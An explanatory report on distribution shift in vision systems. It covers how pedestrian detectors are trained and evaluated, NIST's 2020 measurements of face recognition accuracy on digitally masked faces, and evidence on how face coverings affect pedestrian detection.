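# Distribution shift in deployed vision systems: pedestrian detection when people's appearance changes

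## How pedestrian detectors learn and what distribution shift does to them

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding the people in an image of a street and marking where each of them is. Automatic braking systems, self-driving cars, and some robots and surveillance systems depend on it. Early programs looked for outlines that engineers had specified by hand. Almost all current ones are deep neural networks, which learn the values of millions of adjustable numbers from example images. These networks detect people using whatever patterns distinguished them from lampposts, bins and hedges in the training images, which come from particular cities, seasons and years.

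People's appearance can change after developers have collected their images. For example, many people may wear masks during an epidemic, and road crews wear reflective vests. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. When a detector does worse after such a change, people often conflate three claims: that performance fell, that the new appearance caused the fall, and that the reason was a lack of training images. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first can be true even if the other two are false.

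### From labelled boxes to a braking decision

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous system as a chain of four steps: sense, understand, decide, act. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), which detects a person in a car's path and brakes if the driver does not, follows these steps. A camera records a frame, and a pedestrian detector draws boxes around the people in it. Planning software works out whether any of them is about to be in the car's way, and if so, a controller applies the brakes. If the detector misses a person, the later steps have no information about that person unless radar or another sensor supplies it.

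Training a detector starts with people labelling images. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues describe building the Caltech dataset, long a standard collection, from about ten hours of video shot from a car in Los Angeles traffic. Annotators drew boxes around each pedestrian in a few frames, software filled in the frames between, and the annotators corrected the result. This took about 400 hours and produced 350,000 boxes. The boxes contain only about 2,300 different people, because each pedestrian stays in view for several seconds at 30 frames a second. For questions of appearance, the number of people matters more than the number of boxes, and all of these people were dressed for Los Angeles.

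Labeling and scoring also depend on who counts as a pedestrian. The Caltech annotators used "Person" for individuals, "People" for groups too dense to separate and "Person?" for doubtful cases. By default, the pedestrian score in the EuroCity Persons benchmark, hosted by TU Delft, excludes cyclists, moped riders, people behind glass and people sitting or lying down, so missing a person lying in the road doesn't lower a detector's score.

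In training, the network produces candidate boxes for an image and a loss function measures how wrong they are. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection*, write the loss for each candidate as the sum of two errors: one for the class (person or background) and one for the position of the box. An optimisation procedure then changes the network's numbers in small steps, over many thousands of images, so as to reduce the average:

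average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(prediction for image i, labels for image i)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Every example has the same weight in the sum, a fact with large consequences for rare ones.

### Scores, thresholds and misses

A trained detector attaches a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, to each box. Engineers choose a threshold and the software discards every box below it. To grade what remains, evaluators compare each surviving box with the boxes that the annotators drew, using a ratio called intersection over union:

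overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

The usual requirement is 0.5. Two boxes of equal size reach it when one lies a third of a width to the side of the other, so the test is fairly forgiving about position. An annotated person with no matching box is a miss, and a box with no matching person is a false alarm. Two measures follow:

miss rate = people missed ÷ (people missed + people found)

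false alarms per image = unmatched boxes ÷ number of images

Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to reduce misses and add false alarms. The effect can be large, so a miss rate means little unless the threshold is also given. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. When they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, a detector specialised for pedestrians, rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, and that of YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose model, rose from 5.9% to 62%.

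Engineers also can't set the threshold at zero, because a car that brakes when no one is there endangers the traffic behind it. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) single out "ghost" detections, boxes with no person nearby, as the most disruptive false alarms. They looked for the threshold at which a detector misses the fewest clearly visible people within emergency braking distance. At 30 km/h they put that distance at 22 metres: 12 for braking on a slippery road, 4 for the distance covered during 0.4 seconds of processing, and 6 for a safety margin and the length of the car ahead of its rear axle. Of the 44 detectors they trained, seven still missed one of the 348 people in this zone with the threshold at 0.01. Higher speeds leave less time to react. At 55 km/h, a pedestrian who appears 80 pixels tall in the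 camera that Dollár and colleagues used is a second and a half away.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by the log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings that range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) gives 38.9% as the state of the art on CrowdHuman, a benchmark with many partly hidden people. The best results on easier street scenes are in single digits. Feifel and colleagues found that the usual street-scene score mainly reflects performance on distant pedestrians, who outnumber near ones in their data by 1,269 to 348. One network design ranked second of four on the standard score but last on the people nearest the car when only ghosts (detections where there is no person) counted as false alarms. A pooled score can also hide differences in performance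 across attributes other than distance.

### What can change between training and use

A training set is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which specifies how often each kind of image x occurs with each set of correct labels y. Distribution shift means that the distribution in deployment differs from the one that produced the training set. For pedestrians, it helps to distinguish changes in how people look, changes in how common each kind of person is, and changes in what the label means.

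New appearances change p(x), the distribution of images, but not p(y | x), the correct answer for a given image, because a person in a mask is still a person. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift and give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

Changes in proportion have a convenient form. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat the training data and the data in use as mixtures of the same groups in different shares:

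p_train = Σ α_g × p_g and p_use = Σ β_g × p_g

Here p_g is the distribution of images and labels within group g, and α_g and β_g are that group's shares of the training data and the deployment data. These shares can differ even if nobody's appearance changes. For example, children may look exactly as they did in the training data but be more numerous outside a school. An appearance missing from the training data is the extreme case, where α_g is zero and β_g is not, so the difference between a new look and a rare one is partly a matter of degree.

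Hodge and colleagues use "concept shift" for a change in what a label means, which changes the correct answer for the same images. For example, if one team of annotators counts moped riders as pedestrians and another does not, a detector trained on the first team's labels will show extra false alarms on the second team's test, though its output is no worse than before. Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the set or frequency of the labels while the kind of images that belong to each label stays the same.

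Their review also distinguishes the training data from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign is inside it even if the training images hardly include one. Masked pedestrians on an ordinary city street are also inside the domain, because the manufacturer has promised that the system can handle that street no matter who is walking on it.

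Pedestrian detectors can perform much worse on a dataset they were not trained on. In *Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Pedestrian Detection* (2023), a standard detector had a log-average miss rate of 23.4% on the CityPersons test when trained on CityPersons and 32.7% when trained on CrowdHuman. CrowdHuman has three times as many images, but the extra data did not make up for the mismatch. On the CrowdHuman test, the miss rate was 55.5% after training on CrowdHuman and 64.2% after training on CityPersons. Specialised detectors may not transfer any better. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on crowded scenes and tested them on sparser ones. On CityPersons, IterDet, a method built for crowds, had a miss rate of 47.7%, compared with 22.1% for the older, general-purpose Faster R-CNN. These experiments show that performance falls, but they cannot isolate appearance as the cause,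 because the datasets also differ in crowding, setting, lighting and camera angle.

### Why a missing appearance can cause misses

Part of the explanation is that standard training minimises the average loss, which weights each group's own average loss by its share of the training examples. Suppose one example in a thousand shows a masked person. Cutting the loss on those examples from 2.0 to 0.2 lowers the overall average by 0.0018. Cutting the loss on everyone else from 0.200 to 0.198 lowers it by slightly more. Minimising the average therefore does not prioritise the masked examples, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) traces the weak performance of minority groups to this feature of standard training. If the training set contains no masked people, errors on them do not affect the average at all.

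A network can also lower its loss by using any feature that accompanies people in the training images, even one that has nothing to do with being a person. Zhang and colleagues give the example of sidewalks. If pedestrians in the training images usually stand on one, the detector learns to treat the sidewalk as evidence of a person, and may fail to detect somebody in the road, where a miss matters most. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern in many fields, including medical imaging and text, where models keep a high average accuracy but do very badly on particular subgroups.

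Yang and colleagues put the mechanism into a formula. They split an image into core features, which really do indicate the label, and attributes such as background or clothing, and then use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label given an image as a product of three factors. One factor depends on the core features and another on how common the label is. The factor for the attributes is

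p(attribute | label, core features) ÷ p(attribute | core features)

If an attribute appears with people more often than with other things that have similar core features, the ratio is above 1 and the attribute raises the probability of "person". If the attribute is rare among people in the training set, the ratio is low and confidence drops. If it never appears with them, the data provide no estimate of the ratio, and the outcome depends on how well the network has learned the core features.

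Training methods help with some of these cases more than others. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, clinical notes and other text, training more than 10,000 models. The methods reliably helped when the problem was a misleading cue or a rare label. They gave little benefit for rare attributes, and for attributes absent from the training data they did no better than ordinary training. This is expected, because a method can't give more weight to examples it doesn't have. Starting from a network already trained on a larger and more varied image collection did raise accuracy for the worst-off group. None of the 12 datasets involves pedestrian detection, so the results suggest which kinds of shift are likely to be difficult but don't measure how large the problem is on the road.

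SAM3, a general-purpose vision model, finds people from a text prompt without any pedestrian training. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* describes such models as needing no training data, which is true only of data for the specific task. SAM3 was still trained on a vast collection of images, so it matters which appearances are missing from that collection.

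A case from industry shows how hard the third claim is to establish. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had "apparently" not been trained in rain or in construction zones, where such clothing is common, and so took yellow to indicate a road sign. This explanation is convincing, but it is inferred from the pattern of failures. Koopman also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in training data, and holds that any mistake an autonomous vehicle makes without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. This can be a useful rule for engineers, who should fix the failure either way, but it assumes that under-representation caused the failure, which ought to be an open question. It would be better to test the explanation by retraining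 one copy of the system with added images of people in yellow and another with the same number of added ordinary images, then comparing their misses.

### When the remaining cues suffice

That test could well come out negative. Some appearances make people harder to detect because they remove information from the image, and more training data cannot restore it. A camera captures little that distinguishes a black coat from an unlit wall, however many black coats the training set contains.

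Other changes may do little harm, because a detector can use many cues from a body and doesn't need all of them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had annotations showing whether each of 17 points on the body, from eyes to ankles, was visible. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle, knee or hip than for people with the same point visible. The difference was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 for eyes, ears and nose. People with their backs to the camera, whose faces are completely hidden, had a miss rate 3.3 points lower than people facing it.

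This suggests that the detectors rely far more on legs and hips than on faces, but it is not a test of masks. A point counts as hidden even when the person has only turned away, and people with hidden legs are often standing behind parked cars that hide much else too. A mask covers skin and also adds a pale or patterned patch to the image.

The same experiment shows that detectors can miss people with a common attribute more often than people with a rarer one. Straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones in the test images, yet people with straight elbows had a miss rate 4.9 points higher on average. The detectors were trained on other collections, in which the proportions may differ, but frequency alone still looks like a poor predictor of misses. How much an attribute changes the outline of a body probably matters as much.

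### How an average hides a subgroup

Whatever the cause of a gap, its visibility in a test result depends on a simple identity. A subgroup is the part of the data that shares an attribute, such as people wearing masks. If every person in the test belongs to exactly one subgroup, then at any fixed threshold

overall miss rate = Σ (share of subgroup g × miss rate of subgroup g)

The following numbers are invented. A detector misses 30% of masked people and 5% of everyone else. Masked people make up 0.1% of the test set; later, in use, they make up 60% of the people on the street. For every 10,000 people:

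| | Masked people | Masked people missed | Others | Others missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10 | 3 | 9,990 | 499.5 | 5.03% |
| In use | 6,000 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 200 | 20% |

In the test set, the gap in miss rates between subgroups adds only 0.025 percentage points to the overall miss rate. In a sample of 10,000 people, that is two or three extra misses from the masked subgroup, while chance alone would move the total by about twenty either way from one sample to the next. No one could therefore detect the gap from the overall rate of 5.03%. The overall rate then quadruples because the subgroups' shares change, although the detector and its miss rate for each subgroup stay the same.

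Reporting results for the subgroup separately is the obvious remedy, but it requires labels for who is wearing a mask and enough masked pedestrians, which test sets often lack. If a test set has only ten masked pedestrians and the detector's true miss rate for them is 30%, it will miss one or none in about 15% of such tests and appear to work well.

The identity holds for the plain miss rate at one threshold, but not for the log-average miss rate that benchmarks publish, because a geometric mean does not split into weighted parts. The threshold also affects the size of the gap. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data, the larger general-purpose model missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, by 4.6 percentage points at a threshold of 0 and by 15.7 at 0.75. A manufacturer that raises the threshold to avoid needless braking may therefore widen a disparity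 that was small in the laboratory.

### Recognising a face, finding a face, finding a person

Masks are the best-known recent change in how people look, but much of what the public has heard about masks and computer vision concerns face recognition, not pedestrian detection. Face recognition identifies whose face a photograph shows by comparing two images and deciding whether they show the same person. One basic measure of its errors is the false non-match rate, the share of same-person photo pairs that it fails to match. Face detection determines only whether and where an image contains a face. Pedestrian detection looks for a whole body and does not need a face.

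How much useful information a mask hides depends on the task. A mask covers the nose, mouth and chin, which are a large part of what a face recognition system compares, and recognition accuracy did fall when masks became common. A face detector loses the same region, but finding a face is easier than identifying one. For a pedestrian detector the region is tiny, because on a person 80 pixels tall the head is roughly ten pixels high and a mask about five. A result about one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a headline that "AI cannot cope with masks" can't be checked without knowing which task it refers to.

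Clothing designed to defeat a detector is a deliberate attack, which is a different problem from ordinary changes in dress. People wear masks, work vests and winter coats because of their health, their work or the weather, and these reasons are unrelated to any detector's weak points.

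## Face recognition after masks became common

In the spring of 2020, people in many countries began to cover their noses and mouths in public, and face recognition software built for uncovered faces had to process masked ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was well placed to measure the effect because it runs a standing test to which companies and universities submit face recognition algorithms. It already held dozens of algorithms from before the pandemic, along with millions of photographs. Its two mask studies of 2020 give an unusually clear measurement of what happens when a variation in appearance becomes common after developers have finished their systems.

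### How software decides that two photos match

NIST tested one-to-one matching, the kind of face recognition that checks a traveller against a passport or unlocks a phone. The software converts a stored photo and a new one into templates, which are sets of numbers describing each face, then compares the templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system treats the two photos as showing the same person.

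Two error rates depend on that threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that reach it. Raising the threshold keeps more impostors out but turns away more legitimate users. Algorithms score on different scales, with thresholds around 1 for one and in the thousands for another, so testers compare them at the same false match rate. In the July study, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched one in 100,000 different-person pairs, or about 2,000 of the 200 million in the test.

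The threshold was set using photos without masks and kept the same when masks were added. This represents an airport that does not change its settings when passengers start wearing masks.

### The July 2020 test

The photographs came from US government files. About 1.02 million were portraits from applications for immigration benefits, which staff had taken from the front against a white background. Another 5.23 million were webcam pictures of travellers entering the country. Attendants take these in a hurry, so heads are often tilted and a bright background may leave the face dark. The application portraits served as the stored pictures and the border photos as the new ones. Masks were added only to the border photos.

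The team used software to locate 68 landmarks on each face, then used those landmarks to draw a solid shape over the lower part. They made nine variants by drawing three types of mask at three heights. The types were a light blue mask as wide as the face, the same mask in black, and a rounder light blue mask shaped like an N95 respirator. Each mask reached to just below the nose, to a typical position on the nose, or nearly to the eyes.

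Each border photo appeared with and without the drawn mask. The person, pose, camera and lighting were identical in both conditions, so only the mask could have raised the error rate. This is stronger evidence about cause than a pedestrian detector's drop in performance on a new dataset, which may be due to crowding or camera angle.

Ngan and colleagues tested 89 algorithms, submitted between April 2019 and March 2020, on faces with and without masks. Without masks, the most accurate algorithms had a false non-match rate of about 0.3%. With the highest masks, which hide about 70% of the face, the lowest rate was about 5%, and some algorithms that had failed to match fewer than 1% of unmasked pairs failed on 20% to 50%. NIST's press summary gave the error rates of "even the best" algorithms as 5% to 50%, but the 5% figure applies to the highest masks. With a wide, light-blue mask at the typical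 height, the best algorithm, from DeepGlint, failed on 2.4% of pairs.

Errors also increased with the amount of face covered. For the median algorithm, the false non-match rate was about 10 times its unmasked level with the mask below the nose, 25 times with the mask at the typical height and 36 times with the mask near the eyes. Wide masks produced about twice as many errors as round ones.

Accuracy on unmasked photos was a poor guide to accuracy on masked ones. N-Tech Lab's algorithm ranked first of the 89 without masks, with an error rate of 0.33%, but seventh with typical masks, at 6.4%. Paravision's rose from thirty-first without masks, at 0.88%, to second with them, at 2.8%. A buyer who used the standard benchmark to choose between the two would have picked the one that failed more than twice as often on masked faces.

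Masks did not increase false matches, so they did not make it easier for an impostor to pass as someone else. In most cases false matches became slightly rarer, by less than a factor of two. Lowering the threshold until the false match rate is back at one in 100,000 would recover only some of the rejected users, because the rate had fallen so little.

Access systems usually handle a false rejection by asking the person to try again. A second attempt helps if the first failed because the person was looking away or standing in shadow. Ngan and colleagues warn that retrying may not help with masks, because the algorithm can fail systematically on masked faces, and the person will still be wearing the same mask.

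### Failing to find a face and failing to match it

Face recognition can fail on a photo of a masked person at two stages. The software may produce no template, either because it finds no face or because it rejects the image as unusable, or it may produce a template that scores too low against the stored one. NIST counts both failures as false non-matches, since a missing template receives a low score, but it also measured failures to produce a template separately on 10,000 images of each mask type.

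Algorithms with similar overall error rates can fail at very different stages, so the overall rate doesn't show an engineer which part to repair. With typical light-blue masks, older algorithms from 3DiVi and Idemia had false non-match rates of 68% and 65%. 3DiVi's produced no template for 60% of the masked photos, so most of its errors came at the first stage. Idemia's produced no template for only 0.7%, so nearly all its errors came later.

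An algorithm can mistake something else for a face and compute a template from it, so a low rate of missing templates does not prove that the algorithm located faces correctly. Several algorithms returned a template for every image in the sample, but some of these still had high error rates. One of these, from Ai First, failed to match 26% of pairs with typical masks.

Mask colour also affected accuracy. Most algorithms made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones, and the reason is unknown. A mask of a given shape hides the same part of the face whatever its colour, so lost facial information cannot account for the difference. In a striking example from the follow-up study, an algorithm that Cyberlink submitted in July 2020 failed on 13% of pairs with white masks and 43% of pairs with red masks of the same shape and height. The share of photos for which it produced no template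 rose only from 3.5% to 7.2%, so most of the additional errors probably arose when it compared templates.

A single "masked" category is too coarse for testing, because a trial with white masks would have given little warning of how this algorithm would perform with red ones.

### How far newer algorithms recovered

NIST had told developers that it would test algorithms on masked photos, and it repeated the test on algorithms submitted after mid-March 2020. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published that November, added 65 of them, for a total of 152. NIST did not know which of these the developers had designed with masks in mind. It used the same photographs, added red and white masks, and for some comparisons drew a mask on the stored photo as well.

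Some developers made very large gains. The table gives results for wide, light-blue masks at the typical height, with figures from Ngan and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Submitted | False non-match rate, no mask | False non-match rate, masked | Masked photos with no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 005 | October 2019 | 1.1% | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Idemia 006 | July 2020 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Fujitsu 000 | February 2020 | 1.8% | 50.5% | 1.3% |
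| Fujitsu 001 | September 2020 | 0.8% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 3DiVi 004 | July 2019 | 1.3% | 67.6% | 59.9% |
| 3DiVi 005 | August 2020 | 0.9% | 29.0% | 1.3% |

Idemia and Fujitsu cut their masked error rates by a factor of about 12, while the share of photos without a template barely changed. Their software already produced templates from masked faces and became much better at comparing them. 3DiVi nearly eliminated missing templates, but many of the photos that now reached the comparison stage failed there. Among masked photos that produced a template, the failure rate rose from roughly 19% to 28%, probably because the newer version no longer excluded the harder ones.

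These companies are exceptions. A typical mask multiplied the false non-match rate by a median of 27.7 across all the algorithms from before the pandemic and 20.6 across the newer ones, an improvement of about a quarter. Some of the newer algorithms still failed on 10% to 40% of masked pairs, despite error rates below 1% on unmasked ones. Even the best error rates with masks, 2.4% to 5%, were only about as good as the best rates on unmasked photos in mid-2017. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) put the setback at two to three years in a conference talk that October, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*.

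When both photos had masks drawn on them, many algorithms rejected fewer genuine users than when only the new photo had a mask, but most also accepted 10 to 100 times as many impostors at the same threshold. This may be because two masked photos share a large feature unrelated to identity, which raises the similarity score for both genuine users and impostors. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, a stranger would be far more likely to unlock a phone if its saved photo showed the owner wearing a mask.

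Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates roughly constant whether neither, one or both of the photos showed a masked face. Ngan and colleagues sketch one way to achieve this. The software first checks each photo for a mask. It computes a template from the area around the eyes for every photo, and a second template from the whole face if there is no mask. It then compares whole faces when both photos are unmasked and eye areas otherwise. The companies may have used a different design.

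### Is missing training data the explanation?

The two studies make it plausible that some companies' older algorithms failed because their developers had not trained them on masked faces, and that the newer ones recovered because the developers had added some. Idemia's unmasked error rate roughly halved between its two versions, while its masked error rate fell twelvefold, so general progress can't explain all of the improvement on masked faces.

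In November 2020, the most accurate algorithm on typical masks was still one that DeepGlint had submitted in November 2019. Paravision's, from December 2019, was second. Three of the ten most accurate algorithms on these masks predated the pandemic. Although their developers had not expected NIST to test them on masks, these three outperformed nearly all the algorithms whose developers had expected it.

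There are at least two possible explanations. DeepGlint and Paravision may have had many partly covered faces in their training data, whether or not they collected them for this purpose. The missing-data explanation would then hold, but only for some developers. Alternatively, their networks may have learned enough from the eyes and forehead of uncovered faces to recognize people without the rest of the face. The outcome would then depend on how well a network has learned the remaining features, as in Yang and colleagues' account of attributes that never occur in training. Two developers with equally few masked photos could therefore get very different results.

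NIST cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it tests each algorithm without seeing its training data or design. A developer could do so by retraining the algorithm with masked faces added and comparing the results, as suggested earlier for people in yellow clothing. Without that comparison, the studies show that the drawn masks reduced accuracy, but not how much of the drop was due to missing training data.

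Some of the loss is unavoidable because the mask removes information from the photo. It is hard to estimate from the 2020 results how much, because later algorithms may extract more from what remains visible.

### What drawn masks leave out

Drawing masks onto photos let NIST test millions of images under identical conditions, which it could not have done with masked volunteers. It also made the test less realistic. The software fitted each mask to the landmarks of the face, whereas real masks come in a few sizes and slip, gape or bunch up. Each drawn mask was a single flat colour, with no folds, patterns or logos. NIST also did not study glasses or other eye protection, which could cover more of the face.

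Unlike a mask added to a finished photo, a real mask can also change how the camera captures the rest of the picture. Many cameras adjust their exposure to the brightness of the scene. A black mask reflects little light, so the camera may brighten the image and overexpose the area around the eyes, which the software has to rely on when the rest of the face is covered. A white mask may have the opposite effect. Some cameras use a face detector to focus, and may fail to focus on a masked face or to capture it at all.

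Most of these omissions suggest that real masks would be harder for the algorithms than drawn ones, but real masks could also be easier. A real mask hangs loosely on some faces and may leave more of the nose visible. A drawn mask is a flat patch with sharp edges, which looks slightly unnatural and may disrupt some algorithms more than cloth does. The rankings and broad patterns are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. Ngan and colleagues advise anyone who runs such a system to measure its accuracy on their own images of people in real masks.

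The travellers in the photos were cooperating and mostly looking at the camera, so the results do not apply directly to surveillance video. The studies also did not report results separately for each demographic group, and masks could widen or narrow any existing gaps between groups.

### Results since 2020

The 2020 figures are out of date. NIST continued to test new submissions on masked photos and publish scores, although its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page, updated in March 2025, lists no full report on masks later than the one from November 2020. The later scores are available partly through companies that took part. Samsung SDS's *Brightics Visual Search Claims 6th Place in NIST FRVT "Face Mask Effects" Category* reports that the company's false non-match rate on masked faces was 1.76% in May 2022, which ranked twelfth, and 1.27% that September, which ranked sixth, though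 either score would have ranked first in 2020.

In November 2020 the lowest error rate was 2.4% with masks and 0.28% without, more than eight times as high with masks. By 20 December 2023 the lowest rates were 0.60% and 0.13%, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results for 263 submissions. The masked rate was then between four and five times the unmasked one.

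The comparison is approximate because the two companies report different false match rates for the same test. Neurotechnology gives one in a million, while Samsung SDS gives one in 100,000, the setting used in 2020. If Neurotechnology is right, the test was stricter than in 2020 and the percentages understate the improvement. Both companies have a commercial interest in the rankings, though the scores come from NIST.

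Masks still hid the lower face in 2023, yet the best error rate on masked faces was about a quarter of its 2020 level. Much of the remaining error in 2020 therefore came from how the algorithms handled the visible part of the face, and better software could remove it. It is unclear from the scores whether developers achieved this with masked photos, larger collections of ordinary photos or better networks. Errors on unmasked faces also fell over the same period, which suggests that general progress contributed.

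### What carries over to pedestrian detection

Face recognition error rates do not apply to pedestrian detection, because a pedestrian detector uses the whole body and its images contain little facial detail for a mask to hide. In NIST's border photos, the eyes are on average 38 pixels apart, while the whole head of a pedestrian who appears 80 pixels tall is only about 10 pixels high.

Of NIST's data, failure to produce a template is the closest measure to detection, because it includes cases in which the software found no face. But it also includes faces that the software found and rejected as unusable, and the data come from people standing in front of a webcam. 3DiVi's 60% is therefore not an estimate of how often a car would overlook someone in a mask.

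The method carries over to pedestrian detection much better. An evaluator can present the same pedestrians with and without a change in appearance, keep the threshold fixed, and report results for each variant separately. The spread between algorithms also suggests that detectors with similar benchmark scores may respond very differently to the same new clothing, so a manufacturer needs to test the one it installs.

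Systematic failure may matter more on the road than at a checkpoint. A car's camera records many frames per second, which gives a detector repeated chances to find the same person. If it missed someone in half the frames, and the misses were independent, it would miss that person in five consecutive frames only about 3% of the time. If the person's clothing causes the misses, they are not independent and the extra frames offer much less protection, so NIST's warning about second attempts applies here too.

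The remedies available at a checkpoint do not carry over to pedestrian detection. NIST tested masks worn below the nose partly because an operator could ask a traveller to lower the mask for a moment. DeepGlint's error rate was 0.8% with the mask in that position and 2.4% with it at the typical height. An officer can also check a traveller whom the software rejects. A driver assistance system has no way to get pedestrians to change clothes, so it has to detect them in whatever they are wearing.

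## Face coverings and the detection of whole pedestrians

Masks made it harder for software to find and recognise faces, but no published study appears to have compared how often a pedestrian detector misses masked and unmasked people. Indirect evidence suggests that an ordinary mask makes little difference to pedestrian detection at the distances where a car has to start braking. This evidence is less informative about people very close to the camera, or about coverings that hide more than the face.

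### Finding a masked face

The simplest test of how masks affect face detection is to draw them on photographs and count how many faces a detector still finds. *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance with masked face images* (Golob, 2022) applies this test to two detectors from the open-source library Dlib. One relies on a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, and the other is a neural network that learns its own features. Across four collections of photos, the average share of faces found fell from 0.890 to 0.647 for the edge-based detector and from 0.985 to 0.778 for the neural network.

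As in NIST's tests, only the masks differed, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the photos. On the 330 test images in the HELEN collection, the network found every face without masks and 89% with them. On IBUG, 135 images of people in extreme poses or with extreme expressions, the rate fell from 94% to 64%. The averages give both collections equal weight. Golob counted missed faces but not false alarms, so it is unclear how many of the lost faces a lower threshold would recover, or how many false alarms it would add.

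Golob also tested recognition, on 417 photos of ten people. A network trained on unmasked photos identified 96.6% of unmasked faces and 86.7% of masked ones. After retraining on masked photos, it identified 95.2% of masked faces. The recovery suggests that a lack of masked training photos explained most of the loss. However, Golob did not retrain a second copy on extra unmasked photos, so some of the recovery may come from more training. The remaining difference of 1.4 points amounts to about six photos. Telling ten known people apart is also far easier than matching strangers.

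In *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection*, Iqbal, Shekar and Mishra (2023) tested seven neural face detectors as their developers had released them between 2016 and 2019. They painted the lower half of every face black in WIDER FACE, a standard benchmark of everyday photos. The best scores were 84% on the benchmark's easy images, 80% on the medium ones and 59% on the hard ones, which include many small or partly hidden faces. RetinaFace, which came first on the easy and medium images, scores above 90% on all three sets when the photos are unaltered.

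As with NIST's drawn masks, the ranking is more informative than the percentages. On the medium images, RetinaFace did better with half of each face blacked out than FaceBoxes, a small detector designed for speed, did on intact faces. RetinaFace also predicts where a person's torso is and uses its position to judge whether a candidate is a face. Iqbal and colleagues expected this to help with masks, but they attribute RetinaFace's lead mainly to its much larger network. MTCNN, the oldest of the seven detectors, did worst. *Masked Face Dataset Generation and Masked Face Recognition* (2023) found that MTCNN often failed on drawn masks too, and attributes this to the loss of the nose and mouth, two of the landmarks MTCNN looks for.

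### How much of a pedestrian a mask covers

The faces in a car's camera are much smaller than those in most photographs. Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023), in *Zenseact Open Dataset*, describe a large collection of European driving images from a high-resolution camera. It records 3,848 by 2,168 pixels across a view 120 degrees wide and 67 degrees high, or about 32 pixels per degree. The angle that an object takes up is roughly

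angle in degrees = 57.3 × height of object ÷ distance

Feifel and colleagues give 22 metres as the emergency braking distance at 30 km/h. At that distance, a face 20 centimetres high spans half a degree, or about 17 pixels, and a mask covers about ten of them. A person 1.7 metres tall spans about 143 pixels, so the mask takes up between 1% and 2% of a box around the whole body. At 50 metres, the face is about seven pixels high.

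Real driving images contain few large faces. In *LDFA* (2023), a face detector found 3,765 faces in the training images of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. It found 3,214 smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and only eight that were 96 by 96 or larger. The smallest faces are hard to detect even with current software. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation and 3D Human Mesh Recovery* (2026) presents a tool that blurs faces in driving footage but ignores any below eight pixels. Without that limit, the tool found a few more faces but produced about five times as many false alarms.

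Most pedestrians in such images have no detectable face. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, ran a face detector on the labelled people in two driving datasets. It found a face for 4,456 of 17,919 people in Cityscapes (25%) and 687 of 9,954 in BDD100K (7%). The others were presumably too far away, partly hidden or facing elsewhere. A pedestrian detector trained on these images must therefore learn to find most people by the outline of the head and shoulders, the torso and the legs rather than by the face. This fits Khoshkdahan and colleagues' finding that detectors missed people with their backs to the camera slightly less often than people facing it. Tracking software can also use a person's movement between frames, which a mask does not change.

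A detector in a parking car or a delivery robot might depend on faces more than one in a car on an open road, because it works at very short range. Three metres from the same camera, a face is about 120 pixels high and the bonnet may hide the person's legs.

### The missing comparison

Researchers could start by comparing detection of people with and without masks in existing images. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from Meta, labels about 50,000 people in 32,000 photos. About 3,000 of these people wear masks, 2,000 wear headscarves and 14,000 wear hats or caps. The paper breaks down person detection by perceived skin tone, age, gender and hair type, but not by mask wearing. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that the newer YOLO11 detectors also find most people in FACET, but it does not give separate results for those in masks.

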